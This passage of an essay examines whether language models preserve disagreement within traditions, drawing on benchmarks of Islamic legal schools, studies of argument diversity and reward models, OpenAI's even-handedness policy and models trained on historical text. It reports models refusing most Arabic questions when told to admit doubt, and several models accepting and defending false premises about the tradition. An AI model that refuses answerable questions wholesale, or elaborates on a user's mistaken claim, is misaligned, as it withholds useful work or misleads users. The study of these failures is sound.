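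FiqhQA also gives only one answer for each school. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali-trained scholar who died in 1328, accepted the prayer only if nobody had prayed over the person where they died. This explains the Najashi's case, because he died among non-Muslims. The Hanbali answer in FiqhQA doesn't mention this view. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that extra relevant information may lower a rating from fully to partially correct, so a model that reported Ibn Taymiyya's condition could lose credit. The test can show whether a model distinguishes between schools, but not whether it preserves disagreement within each one.

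### Accuracy by school and language

Six models answered all 960 versions of the questions. One of them, GPT-4o, also rated each answer against the encyclopedia's. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers from the three best models. Fanar is a model that Qatari researchers built mainly for Arabic.

| Model | Language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
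| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 26 | 28 | 17 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 29 | 28 | 23 |

In English, GPT-4o was 19 percentage points more accurate on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues write that Gemini had no such disparity, but their figures show a 16-point gap. With 120 questions per school, a gap of up to about 12 points could easily be chance, so both gaps are probably real. In Arabic, only Gemini's gap was that large.

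All six models did worse in Arabic than in English, although the researchers had translated the English questions and answers from Arabic originals. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 46 to 28 percent. Its share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent, so most of the losses were in completeness or detail. GPT-4o's ratings also agreed less closely with those of human reviewers in Arabic, which may account for part of the drop.

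On a tenth of the questions, Atif and colleagues also told the three best models to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt. Gemini then declined to answer 90 percent of the Arabic questions and got about 1 percent wrong. In English, GPT-4o answered every question and got about 45 percent wrong. With a sterner warning, Fanar declined 84 percent of the Arabic questions but only 4 percent of the English ones, and got 54 percent of the English ones wrong. Refusing at least avoids attributing an invented ruling to a school, but a model that refuses nine questions in ten is of little use to someone looking for a school's argument. A model that seldom refuses gives the reader no sign of which rulings to check.

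### Do errors favour the better documented schools?

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material, particularly on question-and-answer sites such as IslamQA.org. That would fit pretraining experiments in which models usually learned frequent facts more reliably than rare ones. It would also help explain why the gap was larger in English, since most Muslims in South Asia follow the Hanafi school and many people there write in English.

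However, the researchers did not measure how much text about each school the models had learned from. Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. If errors remain in the entries for other schools, correct answers about those schools would sometimes be marked wrong. Fanar's results also differ, because in English it did best on Shafi'i law.

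The Maliki results are especially hard to explain by the amount of text alone. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) chose 38 legal works, partly based on digital availability, including ten Hanafi works, eight Maliki, six Hanbali and five Shafi'i. If those numbers roughly reflected what models learn from, Maliki law should have come second, but it came last or tied for last in all six rows of the table. Digitized legal classics may be a poor guide to what people write about each school online. The evidence supports a Hanafi advantage in English for two leading models, but its cause is unknown.

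The other nine works in IslamicLegalBench come from the Twelver and Zaydi branches of Shi'i Islam and from the Zahiris, a literalist school with few followers today. These works would better test whether models are less accurate on poorly documented schools, because the differences in documentation are larger. But Elmahjub and colleagues report accuracy by task and by model, not by school, and they tested only in English.

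### Knowing a rule's purpose but not its author

IslamicLegalBench has 718 questions, which range from naming a book's author to explaining the purpose behind a ruling. Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 67.7 percent, and the smallest Llama model scored lowest, at 31 percent. The average gives each of 13 tasks equal weight. Only five questions ask for a comparison of different authorities' positions, so one answer among those five changes a model's overall score by 1.5 points.

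The results for individual tasks are more useful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the best and worst models on four of these tasks.

| Task | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the school a book belongs to | 92 | 27 |
| Say whether a book cites another jurist's opinion, and whose | 47 | 19 |
| List the conditions that a jurist set | 47 | 9 |
| Explain the purpose behind a ruling | 78 | 35 |

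Models did much better at explaining why a rule exists than at reporting who disagreed about it. Elmahjub and colleagues think models can discuss broad principles, such as avoiding uncertainty in contracts, in general terms, but attributions and lists of conditions require knowing a particular text. A critic who wants to cite an earlier dissenter needs that exact knowledge. Opponents can easily dismiss even a good argument if a model credits it to the wrong jurist.

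The models also often accepted false statements about the tradition. The researchers included an error in 51 questions, such as calling a famous Hanafi work Maliki and asking how it illustrated Maliki methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 8 percent of these errors, but five of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent. A user who was mistaken about which school held a view could get an elaborate defence of the mistake.

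One example suggests that answer keys can also hide disagreement within a school. The question asks which conditions Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The key lists six. Claude included the place of delivery, which the researchers counted as an invention. But the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi textbook, attributes a seventh condition to Abu Hanifa, that the contract name the place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport. It also reports that his two leading students did not require this. Claude's answer was still wrong in other respects, and the question asked about a different Hanafi book. Even so, training a model to match the key would teach it to omit a point on which the school's founders disagreed.

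### Groups as outsiders see them

Flattening makes a group's members seem too alike, but a model can also describe them from an outsider's point of view. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson studied both problems in *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (2025), using four models, 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. They compared what a model wrote when playing a group member with what members wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating members. For a number of groups, the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations.

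Wang and colleagues trace this to the way people write online. Members of a group rarely label themselves when discussing ordinary matters, so text that names the group often comes from outsiders. A prompt that begins "you are a Maliki jurist" may therefore bring out what others say about Maliki jurists. The downstream preacher's opening phrase, by contrast, drew out the minority's views because it came from the minority's own writing. Wang and colleagues also found that names typical of a group sometimes worked better than explicit labels, which fits this explanation.

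Outsiders describing a group tend to record what sets it apart from its neighbours, and so what its members share. Disagreements among the members are harder for outsiders to see and less interesting to them. Someone describing Muslims to non-Muslims will mention that they pray over their dead, but probably not that the schools disagree about whether the body has to be present, which is what the member of the Hanafi congregation needs to know.

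The portrait may also attribute the wrong reasons to members, such as kindness when their own reason is the covenant in the river valley. A member who repeats this version when criticizing the tradition will sound like an outsider, and other members can reply, often correctly, that the critic does not understand them.

Outsiders can be good witnesses. Mary Livermore was an outsider to the enslaved community, but her account of Aggy's anger is useful because it reports what one person said on a particular occasion rather than what enslaved cooks typically believed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* warns that silicon samples of vulnerable or hard-to-reach people could hinder their inclusion in research, since researchers can simulate them instead of asking them.

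The same distinction suggests that it is better to ask a model for one member's reasons than for the school's view. A user who asks what Hanbalis think about the funeral prayer will probably get the school's standard ruling. Asking what Ibn Taymiyya argued, and in which work, also lets the user check the answer against the book, which is necessary because the models in IslamicLegalBench often credited opinions to the wrong jurist.

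## Unresolved tensions and the pull toward balanced answers

When schools of Islamic law disagree, a model's answer can list each school's ruling separately. An unresolved tension is harder to report, because the same people hold both of the conflicting commitments. The answer can include both and still give readers the impression that they fit together.

Liberals, in the broad sense that covers most parties in Western democracies, generally believe that parents may spend their own money on their children. They also believe that a child's prospects should not depend on how rich the parents are. Suppose a user asks whether parents should be free to buy their children a better education. A model could offer a compromise:

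> Private schools give families more choice, but they can widen inequality. A balanced approach would protect parents' freedom while expanding scholarships and investing in state schools, so that every child has a fair chance.

It could instead describe the tension:

> Liberals want parents to be free to help their children, and they want children to have equal chances whatever their parents earn. These aims conflict over school fees. Places at the best universities are limited, so the advantage that fees buy comes partly at the expense of children whose parents can't pay. Scholarships let a few more children share the advantage but don't end it. Liberals have not settled whether to defend the fees and accept that wealth will affect children's chances, or to ban them and accept that the state may stop parents from helping their children.

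One answer describes the tension between freedom and equality, and the other offers a compromise. Neither takes a side, so a test that counts the sides an answer covers would give them the same score. But the compromise treats the two commitments as considerations to weigh, then proposes measures that seem to serve both, without mentioning that anyone would have to give something up. A critic could use the description of the tension against a private school that boasts of its scholarships, whereas the school could use the compromise to promote itself.

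A compromise can also resolve a crisis if it meets MacIntyre's conditions. An answer that only recommends balance doesn't solve the problem or explain why the tradition's members couldn't solve it before.

Writing "some people value choice, while others value equality" wrongly assigns the two commitments to separate camps, although most liberals hold both. A critic can then argue against either camp but can no longer point out that the same people hold conflicting commitments.

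### What five models argued in 256 debates

Studies of models' essays measure how many different arguments models make and how firmly they make them, but they don't directly measure whether a conflict stays unresolved. Kim and colleagues, whose study included the newspaper debate on cleanliness, used two collections of human essays. One contains 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series *Room for Debate*. The other contains 448 longer replies to lead essays in 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*.

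Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In the basic condition, each model received only the question and answered it several times. The researchers then chose one representative main argument per model and counted how many of the five were unique. They did the same for the human writers' arguments.

| Measure (percent) | Human writers | Models |
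|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3 | 3.4 |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6 | 18.4 |
| Unique supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0 | 9.1 |
| Unique supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Essays with a strong stance for or against | 76.1 | 63.4 |
| Supporting paragraphs followed directly by a proposal | 12.3 | 29.4 |

The last two rows also come from the *New York Times* debates, and the stance figures cover the 97 debates with two clear sides. Only 9.4 percent of the models' essays were neutral, compared with 7.2 percent of people's. About 27 percent of the models' essays took a side but supported it weakly, compared with about 17 percent of people's.

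The *New York Times* comparison covers supporting arguments from 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. People who agreed on a conclusion gave different reasons for it, while the models mostly gave the same reasons as one another. People also tended to cite particular cases, such as the failure to invest in flood protection before Hurricane Sandy. Models more often wrote in general terms about balancing the interests of several groups.

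People often notice an unresolved tension only in a particular case. Few of Amos's listeners would have objected to a sermon on balancing the interests of lenders and borrowers, but he talked about the cloak that a poor man needed back by sunset.

The models' habit of moving quickly to proposals also resembles the compromise on school fees. But the researchers labeled the role of each paragraph, not whether a proposal passed over a conflict.

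Describing a particular writer helped only a little. The researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that perspective. When one model wrote as several different people, on average, 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique, less than half the human rate.

### Arguments that models recover on request

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays varying as widely as possible. A typical model covered about half of the distinct main arguments people had made in the *New York Times* debates. Together, the five models covered 73.9 percent, including 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several people and 67.8 percent of those made by only one. These figures imply that about four in five of the distinct arguments came from only one person. For *Boston Review*, the five models together covered 63.1 percent.

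So the models could produce most of the rare arguments, even though their ordinary answers rarely included them. The models recovered broad, direct answers more easily than narrow ones. In the cleanliness debate, one person argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred and that psychology alone cannot explain it. Only one of the five models produced this argument in any of its varied essays, although it is the closest to how religious people might explain their own practice.

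Depending on the model, 40 to 52 percent of the main arguments in the varied *New York Times* essays matched none of the human writers' arguments. One unmatched argument was that Americans' obsession with sterilization cuts them off from authentic human connection. None of the nine people in that debate argued this, but others may well believe it, so a missing match does not prove that a model invented a view.

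Asking models for variety also made the sides they took more balanced. The share of essays supporting the proposition fell from 56.1 to 49.6 percent, almost exactly the human figure. The share taking a strong stance rose only from 63.4 to 66.4 percent, leaving most of the gap with human essays.

### How the choice of writers affects the comparison

Editors invited the human writers, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree. Nine Americans chosen at random might mostly have argued for basic hygiene without obsession. The human figures therefore reflect the editors' selection rather than public opinion. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that any set of reference views depends on who proposed them and who judged them relevant.

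Reducing each model to one representative argument also makes the models look more alike. Suppose every model makes the same hedged argument in 40 percent of its essays and spreads the rest over four other arguments. If the representative is the most common argument, all five models will have the same one, although 60 percent of the essays argue something else. Five random groups of people might look just as uniform if each were reduced to its most common argument. This affects the figures for supporting arguments less, because a single essay contributes several reasons.

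The editors' choices also make the recovery figures look worse than they are. In samples of up to five human writers, only about 35 percent of main arguments matched another writer's. A single model, writing about five varied essays per debate, matched about half of the distinct human arguments. By this rough comparison, the model covered the writers' arguments better than the writers covered one another's. Broad arguments may match more easily, which would favour the model. A second panel of human writers would be a better test, but Kim and colleagues did not have one.

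Another possible weakness is that a Gemini model judged whether arguments overlapped, and Gemini was also one of the five models tested. In a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time on whether two main arguments substantially overlapped. The stance labels are less reliable, because one researcher checked only 20 essays and agreed with the software on 70 percent of them. Memorization of old debates does not seem to explain the results, since in six recent *Boston Review* forums, 84.0 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'.

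### Evaluators that reward common arguments

Kim and colleagues also tested six automated evaluators, including two reward models. In 102 debates, they compared essays that made a common argument with essays that made a unique one. Every evaluator favoured the common arguments, in 59 to 75 percent of debates with human-written essays and 62 to 72 percent with model-written ones. All but one of these preferences were statistically significant.

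Common arguments may sometimes win because they are better. Kim and colleagues did not measure quality independently, and the evaluator they instructed to judge argument quality showed a similar preference. But the evaluators also favoured the way models made their arguments. When a person and a model made equivalent main arguments, five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in 89 to 100 percent of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, showed no clear preference.

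Preference tuning with a small β exaggerates even slight preferences, so a developer who used one of these evaluators would probably push a model toward more common arguments and toward essays more like those that models already write. Some of those essays would also end up in later training corpora.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models from different companies converge outside formal debates. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. Software scored how similar any two responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page.

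These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses to the same request scored about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief, for example, both use the vocabulary of time. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of responses exceeded that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained.

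Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled the metaphors directly. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2 percent compared time to a river, while many other comparisons each appeared a few times. The answers were strongly concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither research group had a reliable sample of human answers. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its responses more varied by several measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

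Metaphors for time are very different from disputes within a tradition. The other main finding of *Artificial Hivemind*, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine, is more relevant. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and other automated judges. The scores tracked the average ratings less closely when the raters disagreed or when the responses were of similar quality.

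Part of this drop may be a statistical artifact. If average human ratings have a standard deviation of s and a reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation between them is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

When s and e are both 1, r is 0.71. Among responses whose average ratings vary half as much, s is 0.5 and r falls to 0.45, although the reward model's errors are no larger. Responses that divide raters will often have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so s is smaller among them.

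A reward model with errors of that size could still do damage, because it would score some answers differently even though people rate them equally on average, and tuning would then favour the higher-scoring one. An answer that leaves a conflict open may well divide raters, since some will find it honest and others evasive. Its score would then depend more on the reward model's errors than on what people think of it.

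### Whether people find their own views in an answer

Another way to judge balance is to ask people whether an answer represents them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,208 people in the United States, 60 contested questions and eight models. Participants wrote their own views, voted on other people's statements and rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective. Software grouped the participants by their votes. A model covered a group if the group's members rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

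On average, the models covered only 35 to 41 percent of the groups. Even the most representative answers from all eight models combined left 31 percent uncovered. With groups weighted by size, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may vary too much for the average to reach 4. Another possibility is that an answer with something for everyone leaves many people feeling only partly represented.

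On one question, whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, the participants formed six groups. About 61 percent wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, while only about 5 percent took a mixed position that accepted regulation and affirmed gun rights. A model that always gave the mixed position would be giving an answer that few participants held, even though it would seem balanced.

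Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with ratings of political slant from another study. Among seven models, those that covered more groups tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With so few models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about a third of the time. Still, they plausibly suggest that readers see an answer stating several views as more biased than one stating a single centrist view.

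*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning enabled fairly small models to cover more human perspectives than a system that combines models of different communities. But an answer that covers more perspectives may still not explain why they conflict. A parent who pays school fees and a parent who can't afford them might both feel represented by a compromise answer on private schools, even if it doesn't explain why they disagree.

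### Which values models cite in moral dilemmas

An answer shows a conflict between two values only if it names both. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the values that people and models cite when they judge everyday dilemmas. The 1,618 dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, someone with two children can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. Some commenters said that family comes first, and others said that parents owe more to their children.

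The researchers asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, once for every human comment. When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models agreed with them. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the share of verdicts in the narrator's favour differed between commenters and GPT models by about 34 percentage points. If commenters split 50–50, a gap that size means a model gives one verdict about 84 percent of the time. A model that hedges in an essay may therefore still be one-sided when asked for a verdict.

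The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Software sorted the values into 60 categories, and the models' ten most common categories accounted for 81.6 percent of the values they cited, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, so models mostly cited popular values and left out the rest. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' citations and 5.5 percent of people's. Values that people cited more often than models did included inclusivity, communication and child welfare.

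In the dilemma about the brother, a model that appeals only to autonomy will answer that people may spend their money as they like. This answer omits the conflict between duties to siblings and duties to children, although neither side in the thread would have denied that both duties exist.

The forum's users are not a representative sample of the public, and a language model rewrote the dilemmas before the test, keeping only those that no longer resembled forum posts. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o mini and o1. Russo and colleagues widened the range somewhat by naming values in the prompt, chosen according to how often people had cited them on that topic. This raised the diversity of values by 13.1 percent and brought the models' output much closer to people's. The method requires a record of what a community's members value.

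### Even-handedness as a developer's policy

Some of the pull toward balance is deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists two rules that bear on contested questions. By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view, and it should be willing to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

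OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a model's default objectivity harder to override than its default tone. A model may adjust its tone to preferences it infers from how a user writes, but it should stay objective unless a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. OpenAI's reasons are trust and predictability. If a model takes a different stance, people should be able to see that somebody requested it. The company also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

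Another reason concerns OpenAI's own power. The company writes that if its models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be judging morality at a very broad level. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI has tested its models for political bias, but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a press article from October 2025, points out that the company never defined bias. Its tests penalize behaviour such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. None of these penalties would distinguish the compromise on school fees from the description of the tension.

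### Does even-handedness protect users or the status quo?

One argument for even-handedness is that many people use the same few models. Kim and colleagues cite research in which writing with an opinionated model changed users' own views. A company that trained its chatbot to take sides could influence millions of people, most of whom would not know which side it had chosen or why. An even-handed default also protects dissenters, because a developer that took sides might choose the majority's.

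OpenAI's policy may also protect users from flattery. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once users revealed what they believed. Under the policy, an upstream farmer who mentions where he lives should get the same range of views on the covenant as anyone else. A critic can still ask for the strongest version of the downstream argument.

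The opposing case is that even a neutral answer relies on assumptions, usually ones that most people already accept. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that apparently neutral answers often contain the biases of the majority or the developer. An answer about climate policy might emphasize economic efficiency and omit arguments about justice. An answer about free speech might treat American law as the natural framework and neglect other democratic traditions.

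Balance also favors the side that wants no change. If a model's answer is that reasonable villagers disagree about the river, the upstream villages keep the water, because only the downstream families need people to act. A recommendation to release slightly more water would help those families a little, but it would not raise the question of the covenant.

A model's answer also depends on when it treats a subject as contested. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the model insists on an ethical justification first. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* doubts that a model can provide important context while staying out of controversy. OpenAI's rule spares users unwanted lectures, but it could also lead a model to help with a village's drought plan without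 mentioning the covenant.

But even-handedness does not always favour those in power. If a developer's staff and raters mostly support a reform, a balanced default protects the members of a tradition who oppose it. The objection about the river applies mainly to answers that blur a conflict. An answer can be neutral and still explain what each side would have to give up, as the longer answer on school fees does.

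Developers could have raters check whether an answer to a contested question states the drawbacks of each position. Such answers would be longer and less comfortable to read, and the evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested might score them lower. They would also annoy a parent who only wants to compare two schools, so the rule would have to depend on what the user is asking.

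## From knowing the dissent to criticizing with it

An answer that explains what each side of a dispute would have to give up is still only a description. A critic goes further and judges a particular law, custom or plan to be wrong. A model might describe a tradition's conflicts accurately whenever users ask about them, yet never raise one against anything a user is doing. The following argument concludes that a tuned model's criticism will seldom be new unless someone prompts it:

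1. Criticism from within judges a tradition by the tradition's own standards.
2. The dominant reading of those standards is often what needs criticizing.
3. A model learns about other readings only from text.
4. Tuning makes the dominant reading the model's default.
5. A reading that a model does not call up unasked cannot inform its unprompted criticism.
6. Its unprompted criticism will therefore repeat criticism that is already widely accepted.

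Current chatbots are a poor test of this argument. They condemn American slavery, but so does almost everyone today, so their answers do not show whether a model could have condemned it when abolitionists were a small minority. A better test is to imagine a model trained only on American text up to 1850.

### What the 1850 model would have read

The model's corpus contains the Declaration of Independence and many Fourth of July speeches that celebrate it. It also contains the abolitionist press, including *The Liberator*, which William Lloyd Garrison published weekly from 1831, and the *North Star*, which Frederick Douglass founded in 1847 after escaping from slavery. It contains pro-slavery theology too, such as the 1841 argument by the Virginia Baptist Thornton Stringfellow, based on Leviticus and the letters of Paul, that God had approved of slavery.

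Premise 1 is true by definition, since Walzer's connected critic appeals to principles that fellow members recognize. Watkins's *Slavery and Sacred Texts* describes how Americans appealed to the Bible and the Constitution to address the slavery crisis. But Stringfellow met Walzer's condition as well as Garrison did, so using a tradition's own standards does not make someone a critic of its practices.

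Some slaveholders also criticized slavery. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, which Teaching American History's *February 26. Final Reading Packet* (2025) reprints in part, Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery had "an unhappy influence on the manners of our people". He thought people find it especially hard to judge their own nation's customs because they are used to them. Elsewhere in the book he suggested that Black people were inferior. David Walker, a free Black writer in Boston, attacked that suggestion in 1829. Walker also quoted the Declaration of Independence to white Americans and asked them, "Do you understand your own language?"

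### Which reading was dominant?

Premise 2 fits the Declaration, although its dominant reading changed over time. The historian Jack Rakove told Stanford News (2020) that by "all men are created equal," the Congress of 1776 meant that the colonists, as a people, had the same right to govern themselves as other peoples, and was not making a statement about individuals. Americans later came to read the phrase as a promise to individuals, though many white Americans did not extend it to Black people. Some defenders of slavery rejected the principle altogether, as Senator John C. Calhoun did in an 1848 speech.

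Widely accepted criticism could even help to preserve slavery. In 1850 the Presbyterian theologian James Henley Thornwell preached in Charleston on the duties of masters. He affirmed that enslaved people shared his humanity and told masters to treat them justly and give them religious instruction. This criticism from within took slavery itself for granted.

The 1850 model might do much the same. If a planter asked it to comment on his rules for overseers, it could object to excessive whipping or to work on Sundays without questioning whether he should own anyone. Conclusion 6 predicts this kind of criticism.

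### Models trained only on old text

Parts of the argument can now be tested, because researchers have begun to train models exclusively on historical writing. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, is the closest in date to the 1850 example, but it is too weak to be of much use. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked TimeCapsuleLLM about 394 historical events from before its cutoff, and it got none right under the stricter of two scoring rules.

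Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library make up 97.7 percent of the corpus. A separate pamphlet collection contains only five pamphlets, or about one token in 675,000, and there is no separate newspaper collection. Abolitionists published much of their work in newspapers and pamphlets, but an 1850 model built the same way would learn about them mainly from bound books.

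Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from a wider range of sources. Its 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English include newspapers and periodicals. But its developers relied on text-recognition software, which often misreads complicated layouts and poor scans. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that training on such transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. These errors would probably affect a cheaply printed abolitionist weekly with narrow columns more than a well-printed volume of sermons.

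Some dissent never reached print during the period. Lemuel Haynes, a Black veteran of the Revolution, used the Declaration against slavery in an essay he wrote around 1776, but nobody published it until 1983. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth are developing Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, they report a colleague's warning that such models depend on which records survived and which ones libraries then digitized.

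A model can also learn from dissenting text without learning to distinguish it from the rest. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found Talkie only modestly good at imitating a particular decade's style. Talkie tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, probably because its corpus contains more text from later decades. An 1850 model would likewise lean toward the 1840s, when abolitionists had newspapers, and away from the antislavery writing of the 1770s.

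Premise 3 overlooks the possibility of a model working out a reading for itself. Thornwell conceded that enslaved people were fully human, and the Declaration states that all men are created equal. A model could combine the two and object to slavery without having read any abolitionists. Talkie offers slight evidence that historical models can go a little beyond their sources. After seeing several example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it sometimes wrote new ones that worked. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. But Levine and colleagues report that every correct solution was either a one-line program or a small change to an example.

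### Whose preferences does tuning add?

Premise 4 is accurate only if the raters share the tradition's dominant reading, because preference tuning favours what raters prefer. An 1850 model rated by merchants in Boston would have different defaults from one rated by planters in Charleston. Raters from 2026 might favour the abolitionists, which would make a minority reading of 1850 the default.

Talkie shows how present-day preferences enter a historical model. Its developers first fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, which are more likely to teach accepted manners than to question them. They then trained it using DPO, with a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. The judge's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably made Talkie's behaviour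 anachronistic. After it, a smaller version answered in the style of online list articles.

However, modern tuning did not give Talkie modern moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had the tuned model complete sentences about disputed practices. Its completions described the death penalty for murder and the spanking of children as justifiable. They described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" and racial differences as making harmony difficult. The judge had scored Talkie on following instructions, so the tuning put little pressure on its moral views. Whether tuning changes a model's moral outlook depends partly on what the judges score.

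Yakura and colleagues used these verdicts in an experiment with 240 people in the United States and Britain. Participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its verdicts. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

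The participants saw one verdict on each question, and the researchers had prioritized the position Talkie took most often. Some Americans of the time disagreed, including W. E. B. Du Bois, who used the magazine he edited to oppose bans on interracial marriage. Participants who saw only the usual verdict could not learn about this dissent from the prediction task, so some may have judged a whole period by its majority. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

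Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's tuning. They accepted an example answer only if its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". This prevents a model from learning to talk about slavery in twenty-first-century vocabulary. But they used current models to rank the answers and filter the examples, so present-day judgments still affected which historical sentences counted as good answers.

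### From a direct question to no question

The 1850 model's default also depends on how much of the conflict a user mentions. Suppose 1,000 passages in its corpus discuss the Declaration. Of these, 900 celebrate independence, and only ten of those 900 also mention slavery. Another 80 use the Declaration against slavery, and the remaining 20 deny that it covers enslaved people. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how little reason people who were content with slavery had to bring up the Declaration when discussing slavery.

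An ideal base model asked what the Declaration means will condemn slavery in 8 percent of its answers. If the user asks what the Declaration implies about slavery, only 110 passages are relevant, and 80 of them condemn it, so the share rises to 73 percent. Abolitionists can therefore dominate the answers to a direct question despite being a small minority.

Now suppose that 20 of 10,000 passages of advice on running a plantation mention the Declaration. When a planter asks for comments on his rules for overseers, the Declaration would appear in one answer in 500. He would need nearly 1,500 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If he asked for the abolitionist argument by name, it would appear almost every time.

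Premise 5 is almost true by definition, because material that plays no part in producing an answer cannot inform it. But a model that writes out its reasoning may consider an objection before it answers. Developers can also give the model a standing instruction to compare every plan with the ideals its author professes, so that users don't have to ask. The premise describes how a particular product behaves, and developers could change that behaviour without retraining the model. They could not fix a model that way if it had lost the ability to represent the other reading, as appeared to happen to some of the models that Dierking and colleagues trained toward one side.

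Conclusion 6 is too strong, because someone can apply an accepted reading to a case people have not yet considered. In 1820, Congress made the slave trade from Africa a form of piracy. A model that had learned only this widely shared condemnation could still extend it to the sale of people from Virginia to Louisiana, which was legal. The premises support the narrower conclusion that a model's unprompted criticism will usually rest on accepted readings.

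Willison (2025) quotes a similar opinion from the historian Benjamin Breen, who described language models as well suited to "finding the median viewpoint on a given issue". Breen had been testing older models by giving them historical documents. Supplying documents can also overcome the problem he describes, because a user who pastes the Declaration next to the planter's rules has already made the connection that the model would rarely make.

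### Is the mainstream creed enough?

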